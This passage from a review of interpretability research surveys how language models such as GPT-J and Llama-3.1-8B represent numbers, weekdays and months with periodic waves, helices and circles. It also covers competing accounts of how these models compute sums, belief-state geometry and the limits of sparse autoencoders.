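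The line may matter more for the answer than for the inputs. Sums of two numbers below 100 go up to 198, and the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so the four circles place 8 and 108 at the same points. The line could distinguish them, and so could a wave with a period longer than 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons whose effect on the logits had a period of 200.

They also tested whether GPT-J could add with the line alone. They fitted a line to the number vectors, added the positions of two numbers and checked which number's position was nearest. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even with an R² of 0.997, the line leaves a typical error of about 1.6 over the numbers 0 to 99, and an error of 0.5 is enough to change the answer. A wave of period 2, by contrast, puts neighbouring numbers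 at opposite extremes but has the same value at 8 and 108.

This is a good reason for a model to combine waves with a magnitude, even though the task has no wrap-around. It doesn't rule out a model learning a more precise line. GPT-J also has circles, so training may have put little pressure on its line to be exact.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine functions of *a* + *b* described the vector at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

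GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when only about 1% of its neurons were active and all others were fixed at their average values. The input to each of these active neurons was close to a sum of linear terms and sine waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, where the waves had the helix's four periods. Replacing the real inputs with such sums kept roughly 75% of the performance.

This is good evidence for the basis, but it doesn't show that the models use the Clock algorithm. A network that averages its inputs, as in the Pizza algorithm, would also turn two circles into a circle for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication and do not know how the MLPs combine the helices. The helix for *a* + *b* also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, in which every neuron multiplies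 two different functions of its input, allow other methods of addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found part of the missing step in that model. To find a small subspace that carries the answer, they trained a projection until swapping its contents between two questions also swapped the answers. Only 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2%) write mostly into this subspace. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

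The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output with waves of every period from 2 to 150, and none of the neurons best matched a period unrelated to decimal notation. Within a group, each neuron contributes a vector in the plane of that period's sine and cosine, and these vectors add up to one that points to the angle for the integers' sum. The group for period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Switching off both moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

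Llama can therefore use its gates to compute products, but not in the simple form of the angle-sum identity, because in addition problems both readings of each of these neurons depend on both numbers. The list of neurons is probably also incomplete. Most of the errors with only 28 neurons involved two large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods are missing.

### Rules and lookup tables

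Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. They argue that Fourier features are only part of this mechanism.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama-3-8B for each of the four arithmetic operations. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond to even numbers or to numbers with a certain remainder. A program matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the questions that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with those the rule covers. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered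 accuracy on the questions the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less.

Many of these rules can be written as sums of waves. A rule about the remainder modulo 5 is a sum of waves with periods 5 and 2.5, and a rule about a range of results consists mostly of long waves. A method can also add up independent contributions and still be systematic, as the network that adds modulo 113 does when it sums separate scores from five frequencies. The real disagreement between the two accounts is whether the rules combine into a method that works for every pair of numbers. The models make mistakes even on small sums, which gives some support to Nikankin and colleagues' view that they don't. The 91% is hard to interpret, however, because they defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human expectations may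 have shaped the categories.

Circuit tracing shows a similar mixture in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method replaces a model's MLPs with a larger set of more interpretable features, then traces how they influence one another on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, one path computes an approximate sum near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has a different last digit but about the same size.

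The split between rough size and exact remainder matches the split between low and high frequencies in GPT-2-XL. But the step from 6 and 9 to 5 looks like an entry in a memorised addition table, and other features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described simply as waves. For this model, the Fourier basis is a better description of what the paths compute than of their individual features.

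### Digits and carries

Some researchers describe number vectors in terms of digits instead. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions and confirms their role by intervening on them. It also cites earlier work by Levy and Geva, who trained probes (simple models that predict a property from a network's activations). The probes could not recover a number's exact value directly, but they could recover each of its decimal digits.

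This agrees with the Fourier account for the last digit, because every function of the last digit is a constant plus the waves of addition modulo 10. A function of the tens digit contains none of these waves, because it is constant on blocks such as 20 to 29 and each wave sums to zero over any ten consecutive numbers. Within a range of 100, the tens digit depends mainly on longer periods, such as 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20, three of which Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

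The accounts differ more clearly on how a model combines two numbers. Adding digits requires a carry, while adding angles on the circle of period 100 does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for carries using GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, which were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If lost carries caused the low answers, the last digits of the two numbers should add up to at least 10 more often in those cases, but they found no significant difference. GPT-J's logits tended to peak every 10 numbers and to favour smaller answers, which would explain both kinds of error without a carry.

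The helix describes single-token numbers, and carries are harder to avoid when a number takes up several tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B tokenizes each digit separately and so must need additional steps. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add multi-digit numbers and found that it processes the digits in parallel streams. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that some attention heads in larger models pass on carries, and that 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models handle column sums and carries in separate stages. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of ten-digit addition in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary, producing errors of one.

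### Spikes that carry no usable digit

Fourier spikes alone are poor evidence of modular arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, in much older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. The spikes in the count presumably arise because people write round numbers more often.

A spike can be of little use for reading a number's last digit. For example, if the only coordinate of each number from 0 to 99 is the sum of its digits, numbers ending in 9 have a higher average than those ending in 0, so the coordinate has components at the periods of the last digit. But 17, 26 and 35 all get the value 8, and guesses of the last digit from this coordinate would be right for at most 19 of the 100 numbers. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier can't beat chance at reading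 a remainder without power at the relevant frequencies, but that its accuracy can be near chance however much power there is.

They trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's remainders from its embedding. With a transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 96 for parity (the remainder mod 2) and 85 for the last digit (the remainder mod 10), where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored near 0 with the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though these had more Fourier power at period 10. When they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequency of each number the same, the Fourier spikes remained but the score fell to chance.

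Fu and colleagues therefore criticise both Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism is fair for the spectra of embeddings, but Nanda's and Zhou's teams also removed frequencies and measured how much performance fell. Removing a frequency that the model doesn't use would not have lowered performance.

### Where the periods came from

Zhou and colleagues saw periodic stripes in the logits before they applied the Fourier transform, and they compared the resulting sparsity with that of Nanda and colleagues' network. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues' work. Researchers thus got the idea of looking for waves from small networks, and found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the language models' activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark call these periods "initially surprising" and justify them afterwards by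 the decimal system. They used the decimal system as a reason for including a wave only for period 100.

Fu and colleagues later tested the decimal explanation by training transformers from random weights on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, and the models learned nearly perfect remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers and sums were below 1,000 and each was a single token, the results varied with the random seed and training method, and no run produced usable remainders. This second task doesn't favor any particular modulus, because the same sums are correct modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111.

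Fu and colleagues also tested other bases. Models that added in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, as the theory would predict. In base 16, the theory would suggest periods such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and classifiers stayed at chance. Their post hoc explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller coprime numbers. Networks that add modulo 113 also settle on arbitrary frequencies, so the base-16 models may still add with waves whose frequencies the base does not determine.

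The share of a model's behaviour that the basis covers depends on the measure and the task. In GPT-J, the share is between 75% and 86% for sums of two small single-token numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovers only 66%. The results for the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B concern a single layer, with the rest of the model intact.

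## Days, months and other cyclic concepts in language models

Calendar arithmetic has a modulus, unlike ordinary addition. To find the day four days after Saturday, number the days from Monday = 1 and compute 6 + 4 = 10, which leaves remainder 3 modulo 7, so the answer is Wednesday. The days of the week therefore behave like the numbers modulo 7, and their Fourier basis has waves with periods of 7, 3.5 and about 2.3 days. Results from the small networks suggest that a language model would place the days on a seven-point circle and rotate around it, as in the Clock algorithm. This circle is easy to distinguish from the decimal waves of the number helix, because the weekday basis does not include the periods 2, 5 and 10. The bases for the 12 months and the 24 hours include 2 but not 5 or 10.

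### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with sparse autoencoders while investigating whether language models represent some concepts with several dimensions rather than a single direction. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2-small, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. One group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January on the months circle.

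This basis was derived from data, although the idea of looking for circles came partly from the small networks. Picking shapes by eye from hundreds of plots is risky, but the points are unlikely to fall in the right order by chance, because seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders and twelve points in about 20 million.

Engels and colleagues then gave the models 49 questions about days and 144 about months, such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both had only trivial accuracy on the same kind of problem written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it also has circular representations of days and months.

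Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle by fitting a circle to the activations at the word for the starting day or month, then changing those activations. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

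So these models read the starting day from the circle. But the intervention would also work on a model that turned the angle into an ordinary number before adding. Engels and colleagues also examined activations from a late layer of Mistral at the last word of the question. After they subtracted everything that depended on only one of the two inputs, what remained formed a circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the models might be using the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

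### Six plus eight is February

Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours that counted forward by up to two full cycles. They first found where the model does the addition by training projections, as they had for plain sums. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the number of steps between two questions, and the answer changed as expected in 93–99% of test cases. Just after this MLP, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the answer. The MLP therefore does much of the addition.

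Feucht and colleagues found a circle in Llama at the word for the starting day or month. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25. This suggests that Llama does not add by rotating around a calendar circle, because that circle should be present where the addition happens. The evidence is only moderate, because they searched only the five directions of greatest variation.

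Swapping activations between different tasks was a better test. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the answer's subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February, the second month (14 − 12 = 2). Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. In the other direction, copying the subspace activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14 or, less often, 114. These swaps produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

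The swaps also produced different numbers in the addition problems for sums that stand for the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March. Every wave in the basis for addition modulo 12 has the same value at 3 and 15, so those waves alone could not have represented this difference. Llama had computed the sum without wrapping it around the year. Even for months questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps revealed the correct sum, which is 30 in this example.

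The calendar tasks also rely on the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for plain addition. This table shows Llama's accuracy for steps of up to one cycle when they switched off parts of the layer 18 MLP.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 neurons left on | Only the 28 neurons switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
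| hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

These neurons keep their decimal periods in all three tasks, so Llama may rotate after all, but around circles of 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than 7, 12 or 24. The hours task gives some support for this. Each neuron multiplies two functions, and in 17 of the 28 neurons, one function depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of steps. This is closer to the products in the Clock algorithm than in plain addition, where both functions in the same neurons depend on both numbers.

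Feucht and colleagues also changed the decimal waves directly, using directions they had fitted only to plain addition. For example, setting the waves to the values for 6 moved the average answer to a question about months towards June. But they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, and the method largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January".

### The wrong group

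Group theory can still describe this method, but with a different group. Adding whole numbers and then taking the remainder after division by 12 always gives the same answer as adding modulo 12. A small network trained only on one-hot symbols and a modular addition table has no other addition to reuse. A language model has learned to add ordinary numbers from its training text, and Llama apparently uses that addition for months as well. The prediction failed because it was based on the assumption that a model would use the smallest group that fits the task.

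Llama's errors fit this explanation. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. In Llama, accuracy depended strongly on how far the sum went past the end of the cycle:

| Sum before wrapping around | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| in the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| in the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

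The errors are weaker evidence than the swaps, because larger sums also tend to involve larger steps. Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 questions about months that Engels and colleagues asked, although more than half of them go past December. The difficulty may therefore depend on the wording or the version of the model.

The explanation works least well for weekdays, which have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between weekday problems and plain addition, the results fitted a numbering in which Monday is 5. When they changed the waves directly, the best results came from treating Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The main periods for weekdays are 2, 5 and 10. These periods cannot distinguish a sum of 4 from a sum of 14, which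 stand for different days, so Llama must get that distinction from somewhere else.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, which is the only step that needs the modulus. They also studied only one model and did not ask it to count backwards.

### Circles from word counts

If Llama doesn't add by rotating around the calendar circle, something else must explain why the circle is there. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. They assume that the association between two months, meaning how much more often they appear together than chance would predict, depends only on the number of months between them. Each row in a table of these associations is then the previous row shifted by one place. Bamieh's argument about shifts applies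 to such a table, so multiplying the table by a wave of the Fourier basis only rescales the wave.

Simple word-embedding models, which give each word a vector based only on such counts, learn the patterns that the table rescales most. The days of the week make a small example. Suppose the association is 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbouring days, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. The table then multiplies the wave that goes through *k* cycles per week by

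λ(k) = 3 + 4 cos(2πk/7) + 2 cos(4πk/7).

The factor for waves with *k* cycles per week is 5.05 for *k* = 1, 0.31 for *k* = 2 and 0.64 for *k* = 3. The variance of each wave in the embeddings is proportional to its factor, so the cosine and sine with one cycle per week make up 5.05/(5.05 + 0.31 + 0.64), or 84%, of the variance between days. A plot of the days along the two directions of greatest variation therefore shows a circle.

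Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The circle in the word embeddings remained when they set all associations between months to chance level. (They left out "May" when choosing the directions to plot, because it has another meaning.) Other words also carry information about the season. "Ski", for instance, should appear near "December" more often than near "August", so co-occurrence with such words can produce the months' order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle.

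*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also connects circles to correlations in the data, using autoencoders trained on artificial data about months. Engels and colleagues had reported the circles before either paper, so the theory explained a known result. But Karkada and colleagues also used the theory to predict the frequencies and relative strengths of weaker waves, and found the resulting curves in the embeddings of historical years.

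The Fourier basis can therefore come from a symmetry of the text rather than of the task. A word-embedding model trained on Wikipedia learns the circle of months even though its training never requires it to work out which month comes four months after another. This would also explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but cannot answer questions about them.

### What a model does with a circle

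A circle that comes from word counts can still affect a model's answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, well after the addition in layer 18. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven possible answers and moved the activation along it. The most likely answer changed from one day to the next in calendar order. When they moved the activation in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The later layers therefore respond to positions on the circle. The experiment does not show that Llama itself gets from Saturday to Wednesday by moving along the curve, because the researchers moved the activation.

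Points between the days on the circle may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

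Gupta and colleagues repeated the movement around the circle in layer 2, where Llama's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. They conclude that moving around the circle in layer 28 changed the output smoothly because that layer is so close to the output. Seven separate states are still compatible with rotation, because a model that adds whole days needs only seven positions.

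A circle in the activations is not evidence that a model computes by rotating around it. To show that it does, an analyst would have to find the circle where the model combines its inputs and show that changing the angle there changes the answer. The model should also treat adding one day and adding eight days to Monday as the same rotation.

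## What the algorithmic cases had that language models lack

The small arithmetic networks differed from language models in several ways at once. This table compares five cases.

| Case | Which came first | Task fully specified | Inputs | Symmetry | How much the basis explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition modulo 113 | observation | yes | all 12,769 | exact | 95% of the variance in the logits |
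| permutations of five objects | theory | yes | all 14,400 | exact | 39–85% of the variance in the logits, in four networks |
| multiplication modulo 113, without 0 | theory | yes | all 12,544 | exact | single frequencies for 97% of neurons; effect on answers not measured |
| sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J | observation | for the sums only | all 10,000 sums, but not all prompts | partial | 86% of the effect of a number's vector |
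| months in Llama-3.1-8B | theory, but for the wrong group | for the questions only | a set of questions, but not all prompts | exact, but apparently unused | 78% accuracy with only 28 decimal neurons in one layer, against 81% intact |

The figures in the last column are not comparable. Still, success evidently did not depend on predicting the basis, because researchers noticed the waves in networks trained on modular addition before they could explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

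Stander and colleagues listed the advantages they had over anyone who studies a real model: access to every possible input, an orthonormal basis for the functions on the group, a small network, and a deterministic task that is mathematically well understood. They still found the work hard, and the circuits surprised them. Small networks have all these advantages and language models have almost none, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show which advantages a theory-derived basis needs.

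### A complete description of the task

Modular addition can be defined in one line, and that definition determines both the correct answer for every input and the Fourier basis. It also keeps the list of hypotheses short. Modulo 113, there are 56 frequencies to check. For the permutations of six objects, Stander and colleagues could compare each neuron with all 1,455 subgroups. A language model is trained to predict the next token of human-written text. Nobody can write down the correct probabilities for that task, and there is no list of structures to check.

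Describing only the part of the task under study can suggest a candidate basis, but it gives only weak grounds for expecting the model to use that basis. This approach worked to some extent for integer addition, where decimal notation accounts for the periods of the last digit. It failed for arithmetic on months, because Llama reused its ordinary addition. The analyst would also have to know what else the model has learned that could do the job.

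Even a complete description doesn't settle the algorithm, as the dispute over cosets showed.

### Inputs that can be listed

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the complete table of their network's logits, which had 1.4 million entries for addition modulo 113. The equivalent table for a language model is too large for anyone to do this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token inputs, and storing a logit for every possible next token after each of them would take 10¹⁵ numbers. A third input token multiplies the total by another 100,000.

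Most measurements don't need the complete table. If an analyst tests a model on 10,000 random inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most half a percentage point, no matter how many possible inputs there are. Analysts can also remove a direction from the activations one input at a time. And they can list all the inputs of a small subtask, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their 10,000 sums.

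Sampling cannot provide guarantees. If a model fails on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no failures, even though there would be about 10,000 failures in ten billion inputs. Wu and colleagues are interested in short proofs partly because they consider checking every input intractable in any real-world setting. But a short proof requires a good explanation of the network. Even for permutations of five objects, their proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks.

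Sampling also requires deciding which inputs count. Treating all pairs as equally likely was natural for modular addition, but most pairs of tokens hardly ever occur in text, so any average depends on the text the analyst chooses. Stander and colleagues warn that several theories can fit the same observations, especially when the observations come from a small part of the distribution. The number of inputs is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that a basis can be found in a language model, though it makes it hard to prove that the basis accounts for everything the model does.

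### An exact symmetry

In modular addition, raising *a* by 1 always raises the answer by 1, and this regularity singles out the Fourier basis. Language has no regularity this exact. If someone replaced every weekday in a newspaper with the following day, most sentences would still make sense, but "Black Friday" would not, and most words have no comparable shift at all.

A language model's vocabulary lacks a group structure that would determine which functions to compare the embedding with. The one-hot encoding is not the obstacle, because the networks in the algorithmic cases received their inputs in the same way.

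Parts of language do have approximate symmetries, such as the associations between calendar words that Karkada and colleagues studied. An approximate symmetry can determine the strongest waves in the basis while leaving the weaker ones undetermined. In the earlier example of the week, the table of associations multiplies the waves with one, two and three cycles per week by 5.05, 0.31 and 0.64, and a constant vector by 9. Suppose the real table differs from this one by a symmetric error that multiplies no vector's length by more than 0.5. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on perturbed matrices, the plane of the one-cycle waves tilts by less than 10°, because its factor is far from all the others. The factors for two and three cycles are only 0.33 apart, so the same error could mix their waves completely.

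A concept can also be symmetric in only one respect. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges colours on a curved surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness as another dimension. Group theory suggests waves for hue, but it is of little help with lightness, or with temperature, which has no cycle.

### One task for the whole network

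In the small networks, every weight vector splits into parts belonging to the irreps in exactly one way. A language model has to store a very large number of concepts in vectors of a few thousand numbers. If it uses more directions than there are dimensions, the split is no longer unique. For example, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients in a combination of them does not change the result. To choose one description, the analyst needs an extra rule, such as using as few directions as possible, and this rule is an assumption about the model.

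Results from small networks are also less likely to transfer to large ones when tasks share neurons, as in Llama, which used the same neurons for calendar months and for ordinary sums. Chughtai and colleagues argued that findings about small networks would carry over to large ones if all networks learned similar features, and that otherwise researchers should turn to automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Their evidence that networks learn similar features was mixed.

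This difficulty would shrink if models represented unrelated concepts in separate subspaces, because analysts could then study one subspace at a time. Testing whether they do requires a theory of what the subspaces should contain.

### A theory of the data instead of the task

Such a theory can start from the process that generates the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens can't know the current state. They can predict best by using a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

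Let *T*(x) be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, starting in state *i*, emits the token *x* and moves to state *j*. If the row vector η is the current belief, the belief after seeing *x* is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Its three hidden states correspond to what comes next:

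| Digits seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but not for the one after it. After 0, 1 and a random digit, a 0 is certain. After 1, 0 and one more digit, the chance of a 0 is 1/4. A network that treated the two cases alike would therefore predict worse one step later, even though it is trained only to predict the next digit.

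The probabilities in a belief state are functions on sequences of tokens, just as the waves are functions on the numbers modulo *p*. In both cases, researchers can derive the functions from theory before looking at the network. The theory doesn't give the directions in which the network stores them, so Shai and colleagues found those by linear regression.

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs in Mess3 form a fractal. They trained a transformer on sequences from this process and recorded its final-layer activations, vectors of 64 numbers, for all possible inputs. The regression found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well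 on the other 80%. To check that the regression was not simply forcing the activations into the expected shape, they also assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs. The fractal then disappeared, and all points fell near the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is an incomplete test, however, because its belief states can be computed linearly from the next-token probabilities, which the network has to learn anyway. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on both, better distinguishes belief states from next-token predictions, because many of its 36 belief states have the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found the geometry of these belief states in the combined activations of all layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between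 next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

Theory did not guarantee this result, just as it did not guarantee the Fourier basis. A hand-built transformer solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form is a result of training.

These experiments had most of the advantages of modular addition. The processes had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which builds on this work, uses ten-token Mess3 sequences, of which only 59,049 are possible. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the belief states to need more dimensions than a model has, so a model could only store them in compressed form.

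Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied one way to save dimensions. They ran five independent processes in parallel, each with three latent dimensions, and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In a transformer with 120 dimensions, 95% of the variance in the activations took up about 100 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief, gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to orthogonal.

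The processes in that experiment were independent, so the team also tried replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs depend on one another. The networks still began with about ten dimensions, even though using so few made their predictions worse, and those with a lot of noise added more later. This is encouraging for studying a model's concepts separately, but the networks had only five processes to keep apart and more than enough dimensions to do it.

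### Known processes in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models with about two to nine billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these, so the training text is unlikely to have contained them. The language models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. A linear regression could then predict the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

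The high R² values make the result look stronger than it is, because for most of the processes, regressions also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. The advantage of the full process over these simpler sequences was larger where theory predicted it would be, which is more convincing evidence. Balcells and colleagues also moved the activations to the position of a different belief state. In the last third of the layers, this changed the predictions to those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief did not. But every belief state contains the next-token probabilities, and Balcells and colleagues could not show that the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

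This work applies the theory to language models, but not to natural language. The analysts still knew the process that generated the data, because they had written it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that a realistic experiment is hard to set up, since a handful of Markov models can't reproduce English. It also distinguishes the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of concepts. For example, a model could place the weekdays on a circle and separately represent how likely each day is, and it is unclear whether the two are related.

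### The form that sparse autoencoders assume

Without a known process, researchers usually fit directions to the activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains the appeal of this approach: the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which properties to look for. The form of the answer is still fixed in advance. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers z = ReLU(xW), then rebuilds *x* as *zD*, where each row of *D* is a direction of length 1. Training minimises

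‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where *R* penalises non-zero entries in *z*. Researchers thereby assume that every activation is approximately a sum of a few fixed directions, each in a positive amount. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, states this belief openly.

"Sparse" means something different for sparse autoencoders than in the Fourier analysis. The network that adds modulo 113 uses only five frequencies in total, but their waves are non-zero on almost every input. A sparse autoencoder may have a huge number of directions, as long as only a few are active on each input. The ten functions cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) at the five key frequencies form a vector that takes only 113 different values, one for each answer. A sparse autoencoder with 113 directions could rebuild this vector perfectly with one active direction per input.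 This solution is ideal by the autoencoder's own criterion, but it is just a list of the answers, and an analyst would learn nothing from it about angles.

The same thing can happen with a single circle. This table gives the share of the variance that evenly spaced directions miss, if the points are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero:

| Directions | Active at once | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|
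| 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 18% |
| 7 | 1 | 6% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.8% |

Four directions, one for each half of the two axes, are enough to represent a circle if two can be active at once. If the penalty on active directions is strong and many directions are available, cutting the circle into many short arcs works better. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two training runs can cut the circle in different places. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason the learned directions vary from run to run.

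They use "capture" for a small fixed group of directions spanning the whole shape, and "tiling" for different directions covering different parts. They trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, to see which happens in practice. None captured the shapes compactly. Rebuilding a shape took far more directions than it had dimensions, and the ranges those directions covered overlapped. On the circle of weekdays, individual directions responded to individual days. For calendar years, some directions became active every ten years and others indicated the decade.

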